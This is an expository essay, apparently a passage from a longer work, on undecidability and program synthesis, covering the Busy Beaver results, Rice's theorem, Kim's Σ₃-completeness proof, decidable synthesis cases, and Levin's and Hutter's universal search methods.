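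There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines with two symbols. The group built up each rule table only as the machine needed it, which avoided most of the redundant cases and left 181,385,789 machines to settle. Some halt soon enough that a computer can run them until they stop. For the rest, the group wrote *deciders*, programs that each recognize particular kinds of machine. A typical decider looks for a set of situations that includes the blank starting tape, contains no halting situation, and is one the machine can never leave by following its rules. If the decider finds such a set, the machine runs forever.

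The deciders settled all but 13 machines, and each of those needed its own proof. One, called Skelet #1, enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) is devoted to proving that another never halts, and the computer-checked version of that proof is almost 7,000 lines long. The proof checker Coq verified the complete result, including that no machine had been left out.

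Before 2024, a correct table of answers for the five-state machines existed, but nobody knew its full contents. Now we know that any of these machines still running 47,176,870 steps after starting on a blank tape will never halt, which gives a simple way to decide every case. The work also shows that a collection of partial methods can together settle all the five-state machines, even though nobody designed those programs to be easy to analyze, but it gives no method for larger machines.

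The sixth value is still unknown. One of the obstacles is a six-state machine called Antihydra, discovered in June 2024. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, finding the value requires solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture. That conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody has proved it. AI systems have helped solve many other six-state machines, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) credits them with much of a sharp rise in solved machines that September. But the sixth value cannot be determined while any machine that could affect it remains unsolved.

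### Every tester misses a program that another can settle

A tester can avoid wrong answers by leaving some questions unanswered. A tester is *sound* if every "halts" or "runs forever" answer it returns is right, even if it sometimes returns "don't know" or never finishes. The deciders for five-state machines are sound. For any sound tester T, a small change to the halting proof produces a specific program that T fails to settle.

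We can build q around T as in that proof, but have q also loop forever if T returns "don't know". When q runs on its own text, T cannot return "halts" or "runs forever", because q would do the opposite. So T either returns "don't know", which makes q loop, or never finishes, which leaves q waiting. In both cases q runs forever, and T fails to report it.

A better tester is easy to write. Let T′ return "runs forever" when the question is about q running on its own text, and do whatever T does on every other question. T′ is also sound, and it settles every case T does, plus this one. But the same construction produces another program, q′, that T′ misses. A third tester can settle q′, and so on. For any given program, there is a sound tester that settles it, but no sound tester settles every program.

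This is one reason to doubt that the halting problem separates people from computers. Winston Ewert (2024), in *Programmer*, argues that people can only devise "halting detectors" weaker than those in their own minds. Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind* (2025) reports Ewert applying the same argument to artificial general intelligence. A person who knows that T is sound can see that q runs forever, but a computer can also take the text of T, write q and produce T′. The difficult part is knowing that T is sound, and people have no general method for that either. Nobody can tell whether the 25-state Goldbach machine halts, so whatever detector people have in their minds is not universal.

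### Rice's theorem and the programs people write

In 1951 Henry Rice proved that the limit on deciding whether programs halt also applies to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its output is always the square of its input.

The proof takes any program p and input x and constructs a program r that reads a number n, runs p on x, ignores the result, and then prints n². If p halts on x, r prints n² for every n; otherwise, it never prints anything. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program squares its input would therefore solve the halting problem.

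For any other property, we can replace the squaring step with a program that has the property. This works as long as a program that never prints anything lacks the property. If a program that never prints anything has it, we can apply the same argument to the opposite property, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.

Rice's theorem covers what programs compute, not how they are written or how they run. An algorithm can easily check whether a program has more than a hundred lines, or whether it halts on a given input within five steps. Even for a property the theorem covers, individual cases can be trivial. Salvo's *Cannot Compute* gives the example of whether a program will ever print the number 3. No algorithm can answer this for all programs, but if a program's first line is "PRINT 3", the answer is obviously yes.

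Software engineers can reply to Rice's theorem that they don't need to analyze all programs, because they can write programs they know how to analyze. Moshe Vardi (2011) made this case in an editorial for *Communications of the ACM*, after Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko described a method for proving that programs halt. Their tool, Terminator, handled many real programs and found subtle errors that could keep Microsoft software from halting. The method itself may run forever on some programs, as the halting theorem requires of any method that never gives a wrong answer and never stops without an answer.

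Vardi's explanation is that most real programs that halt do so for simple reasons, because programmers almost never think of deep ones. A *termination prover* such as Terminator looks for a quantity that shrinks at every step and cannot fall below zero, like the remainder in Euclid's algorithm. No one has found such a quantity for the Collatz procedure, since the number goes up as well as down, but few people would write a practical program that depended on it.

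This also largely explains why programmers can settle particular halting questions, an ability that Mind Matters (2021) calls inexplicable while granting that people cannot settle every such question. Programmers mostly reason about programs that they or their colleagues wrote, and whoever wrote them usually had a reason to expect them to stop. Programmers would do much worse on randomly chosen six-state Turing machines.

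Vardi does not say what fraction of programs Terminator could handle, and his argument is weaker for programs that were not chosen for their clarity. A virus writer, for example, may have deliberately made the code hard to analyze. But engineers can often refuse to run a program that their tools cannot certify. Rice's theorem does not rule out this approach, though it will reject some harmless programs.

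### The claim that superintelligence is impossible

Popular articles sometimes treat these theorems as limits on how capable AI can become. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", September 2026) argues that because any AI is a computational system, the halting problem rules out an all-powerful digital mind. It also presents this as a refutation of the "technological singularity", which it describes as the idea that self-improving machines will eventually solve every problem.

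The article is right if "all-powerful" means able to answer every halting question. But a system could be better than every person at mathematics, programming and science without being able to do that. People can't answer every halting question either, yet some are much better at mathematics than others. The theorem rules out a machine that answers all of these infinitely many questions, but short of that, it doesn't limit how far a machine can surpass people.

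InternetUA also says that an AI cannot guarantee that an arbitrary task has a solution without doing the whole computation. This is true of a method that must cover every task, but such a guarantee is often possible for a particular task. For example, a search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis would never end, and we know this from the proof, without running the search.

The article reverses the quantifiers when it concludes from Rice's theorem that nobody can create an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees its safe behavior in all conditions. The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right verdict on every possible AI, but it still allows a correct proof about one particular system, or a checker that certifies some large class of systems and rejects everything else. Writers on AI safety have likewise pointed out that no procedure detects bugs in every program,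 but one may still work for a large class of programs.

That reply is less comforting for today's AI than for ordinary software. Engineers can write a sorting program so that it is easy to prove correct, but training selects a neural network mainly for performance, and people may be unable to find a proof that the network is safe. It may also be hard to produce a network with the desired properties. The University of Cambridge describes research showing that, for some problems, accurate and stable networks exist but no algorithm can produce them. It may turn out that no one can prove a particular large network safe, but Rice's theorem does not show this.

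## Writing a program for any task

Verification starts from a finished program, but programming starts from a specification, which may be impossible to meet. A specification is *realizable* if at least one program meets it. For example, "Given any program and input, report whether the run ever ends" is an exact specification, but the halting theorem shows that it is not realizable. So no method can return a correct program for every exactly stated task. Nor can any algorithm return a correct program whenever one exists and report that there is none otherwise. In a precise sense, this problem is harder than the halting problem.

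### Counting quantifiers

Logicians rank undecidable problems in the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski invented independently in the 1940s. A problem's rank depends on how many times "there is" and "for every" must alternate in a statement of the problem.

"Program p halts on input x" means "there is a number n such that p has stopped on x after n steps". A computer can check this for any given n by running p for n steps. A problem that puts one "there is" in front of something checkable is at level Σ₁ ("sigma one"). With "for every" instead, it is at level Π₁ ("pi one"). Each further switch between the two raises the level by one, so "there is … for every …" is Σ₂ and "for every … there is …" is Π₂. A "there is" or "for every" that covers only finitely many candidates does not raise the level, because a computer can check them all. Goldbach's conjecture,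 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is therefore Π₁, because both primes must be smaller than the even number, which leaves finitely many pairs to check.

The Σ₁ problems are exactly the semidecidable ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains.

Four questions about programs fall on three different levels:

| Question | Form | Level |
|---|---|---|
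| Does this program halt on this input? | There is a number of steps … | Σ₁ |
| Does this program meet its specification on every input? | For every input, there is a number of steps … | Π₂ |
| Does any program meet this specification? | There is a program such that, for every input, there is a number of steps … | Σ₃ |
| Does any program fit these finitely many examples? | There are a program and a number of steps for each example … | Σ₁ |

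Verification is harder than halting because testing may never show whether a program is correct. A program may fail on the next input no matter how many it has handled correctly. If it has not yet stopped on some input, it may be stuck forever or just slow.

The question about examples is only Σ₁, because stating it for a finite list of inputs doesn't require a "for every". If the examples state the required outputs, the question is trivial, since a program can contain a table of them. But an example may state only a test that the output has to pass, such as "On input 0, print a complete record of g running on x until it stops". Some program fits this example if and only if g halts on x, so the question is exactly as hard as the halting problem.

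Every level contains problems that belong to no lower level. A problem is *complete* for its level if every other problem at that level can be translated into it, which makes it as hard as any of them. Halting is complete for Σ₁, and verification is complete for Π₂.

### Why realizability is complete for Σ₃

Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ₃⁰-Complete*, proved that deciding whether a specification is realizable is complete for Σ₃. (The superscript 0 means that the quantifiers range over numbers.) The proof uses a small programming language with whole-number arithmetic, assignments, "if" and "while", which is enough to express any algorithm. In simplified notation, a specification φ is realizable exactly when

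∃p ∀x ∃r: r is a complete record of p running on x, and x, p and r pass the test φ.

Kim treats a program as text and codes the text as a number. Researchers usually describe synthesis as a search for a function, but a quantifier over functions would not fit into this hierarchy. The record r is also a number, which codes the result of every part of the calculation. For the expression 1 + x + 1 with x = 3, the record contains 4 for 1 + x and 5 for the whole. A computer checks the record by comparing each result with the results it depends on. For a loop, the record lists each variable's value after each pass, and the computer checks that each entry follows from the one before. All this checking is finite, and Kim assumes that the test φ is too. That leaves three unbounded quantifiers, starting with "there is", so the problem is at level Σ₃ or lower.

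To rule out a cleverer formula with fewer quantifiers, Kim translates a problem already known to be complete for Σ₃ into a question about realizability. The problem is whether a given program g runs forever on only finitely many inputs. For example, suppose g tries to write its input as a sum of eight cubes of non-negative whole numbers, and loops forever if it fails. Then g runs forever only on 23 and 239, because every other number is such a sum.

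In a slightly simplified version of Kim's translation, the specification for g has two requirements:

1. The program must halt on every input y.
2. If y is greater than the number that codes the program's own text, the output must be a complete record of g halting on y.

Suppose that g runs forever on only finitely many inputs, and let N be the largest of them. Then a program can print 0 for inputs up to N, and run g and print the record for larger ones. Its text contains N, so with any ordinary way of coding text the code number is larger than N, and the program meets the specification. Conversely, if some program with code number c meets the specification, then g halts on every input above c, which leaves only finitely many inputs on which it could run forever. The specification is therefore realizable exactly when g runs forever on only finitely many inputs. (In Kim's own version, part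 of the program also prints its own text. A theorem that Kleene published in 1938 guarantees that such programs exist.)

### What a perfect verifier could do

Suppose someone had a perfect verifier, a device that always determines correctly whether a given program meets a given specification. No algorithm can do this, but logicians often study what would follow from having such a device, which they call an *oracle*.

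With a perfect verifier, programming would become a simple search. We could list all programs in order of length and submit them one by one until the verifier accepted one. If any program met the specification, this search would find the shortest one that did.

If no program meets the specification, the search never ends, and Kim's theorem implies that no better method can fix this in general. Suppose that an algorithm with access to the verifier could recognize every unrealizable specification. Running it alongside the search would decide realizability. But an algorithm that can consult an oracle for Π₂ questions cannot decide a Σ₃-complete problem, just as an ordinary algorithm cannot decide the halting problem. The verifier can reject programs one at a time, but there are infinitely many of them. (If the specification also sets a maximum length for the program, only finitely many candidates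 remain, and the verifier can reject them all.)

Without a perfect verifier, no algorithm can even write a correct program for every specification that is *known* to be realizable. For any program g and input x, consider the specification that a program must halt on every input n and, if g stops on x at exactly step n, must have a code number of at least n. This specification is always realizable because g stops on x at most once, so any program that always halts will do if its text is long enough. If an algorithm could produce such a program for every g and x, we could take that program's code number c and run g on x for c steps. If g had not stopped by then, it never would, so we would have solved the halting problem.

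In practice, a proof checker has to replace the perfect verifier. A computer can search through all pairs of a program and a candidate proof that the program is correct, and it will find a program whenever the chosen axioms can prove one correct. Whether such a program exists is therefore only a Σ₁ question, but the search will miss some correct programs. For example, suppose a program reads n, checks the first n proofs from ZFC, and loops forever if one of them proves 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, this program halts on every input, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. Missing one correct program may not matter, since another program for the same task may have a proof.

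For simpler programs, a proof search can be guaranteed to find a program that meets the specification if one exists. Hajdu, Hozzová and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Completeness of Synthesis under Realizability Assumptions using Superposition* for specifications in first-order logic and programs built from "if … then … else" without loops or recursion. Their theorem prover builds a program while it searches for a proof. In one example, there are two workshops, Vampire on Friday and PAAR on Saturday. Given that today is one of those days, the task is to name today's workshop, and the prover produces the program "if today is Friday then Vampire, else PAAR". An earlier version of the method could miss programs that exist. If no such program exists, the search may go on forever.

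### When only the output matters

The specifications in the last two arguments put conditions on the program's own text, which most programming tasks do not. Kim also considers what happens if a specification may refer only to the input and the output, and an algorithm can check whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. In that case, one simple program always works if any program does:

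1. Read the input.
2. Go through all possible outputs in order.
3. Print the first one that passes the test.

If every input has an acceptable output, this program eventually finds one, so it meets the specification. If some input has none, no program can meet the specification. Inserting the test into these three lines is therefore a general method of programming for tasks of this kind.

The method works even if nobody knows whether the specification is realizable. Take the task "given an even number greater than 2, print two primes that add up to it". A three-line program is correct if Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproven, is true. If the conjecture is false, the task is impossible.

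It is still undecidable whether such a specification is realizable, that is, whether every input has an acceptable output. Kim shows that this problem is Π₂-complete, one level below the general problem. It is this hard because, for any program g, the specification "given x, print the number of steps after which g stops on x" is realizable exactly when g halts on every input.

Both of Kim's conditions are necessary. Every halting question has a right answer, but no algorithm can always check it, so the program would have no test for its third step. For the task "given k, print three whole numbers whose cubes add up to k", the test is easy, but no output is acceptable when k is 4, so the program never stops on that input.

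Much ordinary programming still meets the conditions, including sorting lists, factoring numbers and solving puzzles. But the program can be very slow. To sort ten numbers between 0 and 99, it may have to try most of the 10²⁰ lists of ten such numbers, which would take a computer about three years at a trillion lists per second. Faster search methods exist, but a programmer who wants a fast program would normally include speed in the specification.

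A time limit restricts how the program runs as well as what it outputs. Suppose the program must answer within n² steps when the input has n digits. Trying every output will usually take too long, so the three-line program is no longer enough to show that the task can be done. However, the limit makes verification easier, because a computer can stop each test run after n² steps. The formula no longer needs "there is a number of steps", and realizability becomes a Σ₂ question: is there a program such that, for every input, the first n² steps produce an acceptable output?

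Restricting the programming language can have a similar effect. Kim shows that synthesis is complete for Σ₂ in languages without loops, where every program halts. For example, suppose each program in the language only prints a fixed number c. We could then require that, for every pair of inputs x and n, either x is at most c or g has not halted on x within n steps. Some c meets this requirement exactly when g halts on only finitely many inputs, and deciding whether g does so is already complete for Σ₂.

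Kim also describes a case that returns to Σ₃ even though the specification does not mention the program's text. The programs again print a fixed number c, but the specification may refer to halting. It requires that for every input x, either x is at most c or g halts on x. Whether such a c exists is again the problem of finitely many exceptions.

So Kim's Σ₃ result does not show that every kind of programming is this hard. The specifications in the proof are artificial, and without the conditions on the program's text, it is easy to write a correct program whenever one exists. But engineers also want programs that are short, fast or written in a particular language, and any of these requirements can rule out the three-line program.

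### Repairing a program after each counterexample

Many synthesis tools use *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), which avoids handling all inputs at once. The tool finds a program that is correct on a few example inputs. A verifier then looks for an input on which the program fails. If it finds one, the tool adds that input to the examples and looks for a new program. If there is no such input, the program is correct and the tool stops.

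Kim gives an example in which this never ends, adapted from *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2020). The program has two variables, x, which starts at 0, and y, which starts at some number a. At the end, x must equal a. The language allows a program to set x to a constant, compare y with a constant, and carry out several instructions in order, but it does not allow the obvious solution, "set x to y".

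Suppose the first example is a = 3. The program "set x to 3" is correct for this example but fails when a is 4. The tool can repair this by adding "if y is 4, set x to 4". The new program fails when a is 5, another line fixes that, and so on. If C is the largest constant in the program, x can never end up as C + 1, so there is always another counterexample, and even a perfect verifier would only keep supplying them.

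Kim uses this example to argue that CEGIS is not the best possible way to get from finitely many examples to all inputs. But no program in this language performs the task, so the tool's failure is that it doesn't detect this, not that it misses a correct program. In a language where every program halts, CEGIS with a perfect verifier will find a correct program if there is one, provided that the tool always proposes the shortest program that fits its examples. Each wrong program can come up only once, because its counterexample then rules it out, and only finitely many programs are no longer than the correct one. Without this shortest-first rule, the search may never end. If the language did allow "set x to y", for example, a tool that always added another "if" line instead could still go on forever.

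Hu and colleagues also give an even simpler impossible task, finding a constant greater than every input. For any finite set of inputs, one more than the largest works, but no constant works for all possible inputs. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019) had already shown that some impossible tasks have a solution for every finite set of examples, so testing on examples cannot show that these tasks are impossible.

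In other cases, a few examples are enough to prove a task impossible. Suppose the task is to compute 2x + 2, but the language can only add 3x repeatedly, starting from 0. On input 1, every program produces a multiple of 3, but the required output is 4, so no program works. Hu and colleagues automated this reasoning in a tool called NAY, which calculates all the outputs that programs in a language can produce on the given examples. It proved 70 of 132 test problems impossible, including 11 that an earlier tool could not handle. They also showed that an algorithm can always decide whether any program fits a finite set of examples when the programs only add and subtract whole numbers, with or without conditionals.

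One can also reason about all inputs at once. *Unrealizability Logic* (Kim, D'Antoni and Reps, 2023) presents a system of formal proofs about infinite sets of programs. In one example, a program may add 2 to x any number of times, or add 3 any number of times, but may not mix the two. It must start from a multiple of 6 and reach a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6. Such a number is neither even nor a multiple of 3, but adding 2s always gives an even number and adding 3s always gives a multiple of 3, so no allowed program can succeed. The same system can handle tasks like the constant that must exceed every input. Like the deciders for five-state Turing machines, these techniques settle many cases but not all.

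### Specifications that an algorithm can always settle

For some restricted kinds of programming, an algorithm can always either produce a correct program or report that none exists. The easiest case is a language whose values come from a fixed finite set. *What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?* (Caulfield, Rabe and colleagues, 2015) gives a general algorithm for this case. The language may have infinitely many expressions, but they can compute only finitely many different functions. An algorithm can build up the possible functions from simpler ones until no new ones appear, then check whether any of them meets the specification.

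Synthesis can be decidable even when there are infinitely many possible values. Krogmeier, Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Decidable Synthesis of Programs with Uninterpreted Functions*, study programs whose basic operations, such as "next" and "key", have no fixed meaning. Such a program is correct only if it works whatever these operations do. In one of their examples, a program loops through a linked list to check whether it contains a key k, and the algorithm has to fill two gaps, one before the loop and one inside it. One solution sets the answer to "false" before the loop, then changes it to "true" inside the loop if the current item has key k.

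If the program must also return a particular item with that key, chosen in advance but hidden from the program, no solution exists, because several items may have the same key. The algorithm correctly reports this, which it can do because it considers all programs together instead of testing them one by one. It represents each program as a tree and constructs an automaton, a simple machine with finitely many states, that accepts exactly the trees of correct programs. A second automaton accepts the trees of programs the user allows. The algorithm combines the two and checks whether the result accepts at least one tree.

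The programs have to satisfy a condition called *coherence*. Roughly, a program must not compute the same thing twice, and it must make any assumption that two values are equal before it has done much with them. Krogmeier and colleagues proved that without this condition the problem is undecidable, even for programs with no loops or conditionals. With it, the problem is decidable, but the running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, and they showed that this is unavoidable in the worst case.

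Alonzo Church posed the best-known decidable synthesis problem, which concerns circuits that run forever. At each moment the circuit receives one bit and must output one bit before it receives the next. The specification defines which infinite output sequences are acceptable for each infinite input sequence. It can refer to moments, their order and sets of moments, but cannot include general arithmetic on them.

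No circuit can satisfy the specification "each output bit equals the next input bit", even though every input sequence has exactly one correct output sequence, because the circuit would need each input bit before it arrives. The three-line program from earlier doesn't help, since it works only if the whole input is available before the output begins. If the specification is "each output bit after the first equals the previous input bit", a circuit that stores one bit is enough.

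J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber proved in 1969 that an algorithm can decide every case of this problem. Drucker and Rabinovich (2025), in *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems*, describe the proof in four steps:

1. Turn the specification into an automaton that reads the input and output sequences together.
2. Turn the automaton into a game in which one player chooses the input bits and the other chooses the output bits. The output player wins if the two sequences meet the specification.
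3. Determine which player can always win, and find a winning strategy.
4. If the output player can always win, turn the strategy into a circuit.

For the specification "each output bit equals the next input bit", the input player wins by waiting for each output bit and then choosing the opposite as the next input bit. The game has finitely many positions, so an algorithm can work out the winner even though each play lasts forever. The theorem also shows that if any machine, even one with unlimited memory, can meet such a specification, then so can a machine with finitely many states, which the algorithm constructs.

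Church's own formulation was broader, allowing specifications that use more arithmetic. Researchers narrowed the problem to finite-state circuits only after Büchi and Landweber's solution. Drucker and Rabinovich extend the decision method to some systems with infinitely many states, including games with a stack of unlimited height. So synthesis can remain decidable even with unlimited memory, if the specification language is weak enough.

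Arithmetic makes this much harder. For specifications that add and multiply rational numbers, *Program Synthesis for Non-Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) gives methods that always find a program when one exists, but only for restricted classes of formulas. Its methods for other formulas never return a wrong program but may fail to find a correct one.

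## Search procedures that are general but slow

The three-line program that tries every possible output soon becomes too slow to be useful as the outputs get longer. To sort a million numbers between 0 and 99, it might have to try a number of lists that is two million digits long. Yet the right list is easy to produce, because a short program can sort any list. The best reason to say that a general method exists is a method published in 1973 by Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, which searches through programs instead of outputs.

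### Running every program at once

Computer scientists call the method *universal search* or Levin search. It has three rules:

1. Run all programs side by side on the given input.
2. Give a program of l bits a share 2⁻ˡ of the total running time, so that each extra bit halves the share.
3. Whenever a program prints something, check whether it is a solution, and stop if it is.

The shares must not add up to more than 1. There are 2ˡ strings of l bits, so if every string were a program, the programs of any one length would use up all the time. A language in which no program is the beginning of another avoids this. For example, if the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, their shares would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. L. G. Kraft showed in 1949 that the total never exceeds 1 in such a language.

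A computer cannot run infinitely many programs at once, so it works in rounds. In round i, it takes each program of up to i bits and runs it from the beginning for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps, where l is the program's length in bits. In round 10, a 10-bit program gets one step and a 3-bit program gets 128. Kraft's result implies that the whole round takes at most 2ⁱ steps, which is 1,024 for round 10.

Suppose a program of l bits takes t steps to produce a solution and check it. If it gets a 2⁻ˡ share of the search's steps, it finishes by the time the whole search has taken 2ˡ × t steps. Working in rounds takes a little longer. The program finishes no later than the first round i in which 2ⁱ is at least 2ˡ × t. That round takes fewer than 2 × 2ˡ × t steps, and so do all the earlier rounds combined, so the total is under 4 × 2ˡ × t.

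For a 100-bit program, the factor 2ˡ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the program runs in a millisecond, the search may take 4 × 10¹⁹ years, about three billion times the age of the universe. One hundred bits is only about twelve characters of ordinary text, and each further character multiplies the time by 256.

But the factor depends only on the program, not on the input. Suppose that some 100-bit program sorts lists. For ten numbers, trying all 10²⁰ lists would be quicker than universal search. For a million numbers, a good sorting program makes about 20 million comparisons, so universal search takes something like 10³⁷ steps. That is still far too many to carry out, but the number of lists to try would have two million digits.

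If some program factors large numbers in polynomial time, then universal search does too, even if nobody ever discovers that program, because a polynomial multiplied by a constant is still a polynomial. A method is usually defined as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, so universal search is feasible for every task that has a feasible method and whose solutions can be checked.

The method also gives a way to measure the difficulty of a single instance. *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, a talk Levin gave in 2021, defines this difficulty as the smallest value of l + log₂ t among programs that produce a solution. We can then ask how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, not just how hard it is to prove theorems in general. Universal search reaches solutions roughly in order of this measure, so it may find a long, orderly proof before a short one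 that is harder to find.

### Hutter's algorithm

Universal search works well only if checking an answer is quick. For some tasks, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), the obvious check is to do the work again. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced the check on each output with a proof about the program that produces it.

Hutter's algorithm starts from an exact specification, which can be a slow program for the same task. The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, while a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes about n²·⁸¹, multiplied by a constant. Given the school method, Hutter's algorithm looks for something faster by running three processes in parallel:

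- The first gets 10% of the time. It lists all formal proofs and picks out those which prove that some program p computes the same function as the original and takes at most t(x) steps on any input x.
- The second also gets 10%. It calculates these time limits for the actual input and keeps track of which program has the lowest.
- The third gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest limit so far for 1 step, then from the beginning for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a better program turns up. When a run finishes, it prints the result and everything stops.

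For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c.

The factor of 5 comes from the third process, which keeps starting over with twice the allowance. It may use up to 4t(x) steps, and because it gets only 80% of the computer's time, the total can reach 5t(x). The middle term is the time spent calculating the time limit. The constant d is exponential in the combined length of the program and the formula for its limit, but a formula like n²·⁸¹ takes only about (log n)² steps to calculate, so this term hardly matters for very large matrices.

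The last term, c, is the time needed to find the proof. For a proof of L bits, it is on the order of 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹ × L² steps, because the first process may have to go through every shorter text. Even if the proof were only 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters, c would be more than 10³⁰⁰. The multiplication would take less time than this unless the matrices had at least about 10¹⁰⁷ rows, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Real proofs that a program is correct and fast are much longer than 125 characters. Hutter concedes that c "somewhat spoils the practical applicability" of the algorithm.

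Still, the theorem improves on Levin's in that c is added only once, while Levin's exponential factor multiplies the running time on every input. If the algorithm has to handle many inputs, it can keep the proofs it has already found.

The algorithm considers only programs whose correctness and speed can be proved, so it will miss a faster program that works but has no such proof. This restriction is essential because some functions have no fastest program. Manuel Blum showed in 1967 that every program for such a function can be replaced by a faster one. Hutter's theorem avoids this problem by comparing the algorithm only with programs that have these proofs.

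Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the axioms cannot prove Hutter's own algorithm correct. The algorithm runs whatever programs the axioms prove correct, so a proof from those axioms that the algorithm is correct would also prove the axioms consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Universal search needs the user to supply a test for solutions, and Hutter's algorithm needs an exact specification and a program that provably meets it. Hutter says the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. Universal search finds a solution if one exists but otherwise runs forever, so it can't decide whether a problem has a solution.

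### The argument over constants

Levin recalls that Kolmogorov found the optimality result too abstract and was more interested in a remark that all search problems can be translated into a single one. Levin published both results in the same paper.

Later critics have mostly objected to the size of the constant. Dave Bacon argues in his blog post *Searching for Bobby Fisher* that the constant does matter and is usually absurdly large. Hutter similarly warns that big-O notation hides constants, treating 10⁴² the same as 1.

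A stronger objection than the size of the constant is that "optimal up to a constant" compares universal search with someone who already has the right program. For an unsolved problem, finding that program is usually the hard part, and the factor 2ˡ reflects the work of finding it by blind guessing. The theorem leaves this difficulty out of the comparison by treating 2ˡ as a constant.

Defenders can reply that no other method does better in general, because any cleverer search is one of the programs that universal search runs. Hutter applies this argument to a very crude version that Ming Li and Paul Vitányi described. It runs numbered programs in the pattern 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on, so program 1 gets every second step, program 2 every fourth, and program k one step in 2ᵏ. Levin's version is one of these numbered programs, so the crude version is slower by at most a constant factor,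 even though Levin's looks far superior. The argument is correct, but it will not persuade anyone who already objects to ignoring constant factors.

Levin counters that the constants may not have to be enormous, because they depend on the programming language. A program that takes 100 bits in one language might take 20 in another that has the right operations built in, which would reduce the factor from 10³⁰ to about a million. Every wasted bit doubles the time, so the language has to be very concise. Levin suspects that human brains contain something like this, since they evolved for "jumping in trees" and yet people prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

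This is weak evidence for a method that is both universal and fast. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took more than three centuries and drew on a huge literature, so much of the "program" already existed when Andrew Wiles began. People also tend to hear more about the problems mathematicians solved than about the ones they didn't. Levin admits that the idea is "just a feeling", and instead poses the exact question of whether there is an algorithm for a fully general search problem that no other algorithm can beat by a factor of ten, even on some infinite set of instances.

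A better language can help only so much, because in any language at most 2²⁰ programs, about a million, can each have a share of at least 2⁻²⁰. Making some programs shorter makes others longer. So we can make the constant small for the programs we will need, but only if we have some idea in advance which ones they are.

### Putting likelier programs first

Ray Solomonoff suggested in the 1980s that experience could supply that idea. If parts of earlier solutions recur, a searcher can give them short names, which shortens any new program that uses them. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, generalize this by proving that any probabilities can replace Levin's shares 2⁻ˡ. The factor 2ˡ then becomes 1 divided by the probability of the right program, apart from the overhead of running one program inside another. If a trained model assigns the right program a probability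 of one in a million, the search takes about a million times as long as running that program. A hint that supplies ten useful bits makes the search about a thousand times faster.

In this setting, as Achille and Soatto point out, learning is not needed to get the right answer, and only makes the search shorter.

*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes a version of universal search that solves one problem after another and reuses what it found earlier. The review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) reports that, from 2017, small neural networks were used to predict which operations a program would contain from examples of its inputs and outputs. Trying those operations first made the search about ten times faster. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes a method in which a language model proposes whole programs and the one with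 the fewest errors on examples set aside for testing is kept. This worked with 200 examples on tasks where networks trained directly on the examples failed even with 100,000.

The same idea applies to problems that require a series of choices, such as moves in a puzzle. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) introduced *Levin tree search*, in which a trained model assigns a probability to each possible move. The search always continues from the position with the lowest value of (d + 1)/π, where d is the number of moves so far and π is the product of their probabilities. It explores at most (d + 1)/π positions before it finds a solution, with d and π measured at that solution. For a solution of ten moves, the limit is 11,264 positions if the model assigns each correct move a probability of 1/2, and 31 if it assigns each one 9/10.

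If guidance leaves every candidate with some positive probability, the search will still find any solution that exists, and only how long it takes changes. A bad model can make the search much slower, but a search that spends half its time on the model's order and half on Levin's original shares takes at most about twice as long as the better of the two. If the guidance discards some candidates altogether, the search is no longer guaranteed to find a solution and is at best a method that usually succeeds.

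*Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides its effort among searches starting from many different positions. It gives more time to positions that seem closer to the goal, but it gives some time even to unpromising ones. On a game in which the player collects diamonds, with 30% of the map filled with irrelevant dirt, one version of the method solved all 10,000 training problems. An earlier method that generates intermediate goals had solved 11 when it ran out of time. On test problems from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, however, an older method called weighted A* explored fewer positions than the new method.

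*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) uses a language model to guide a similar search through reasoning steps written in ordinary text. There are too many possible next steps to consider them all, so the program samples a few. With a fixed budget, this was about as accurate as the other search methods tested, or more accurate. The paper's guarantee limits the time needed to reach a final answer, but that answer may be wrong, and the guarantee covers only the part of the tree that the program sampled.

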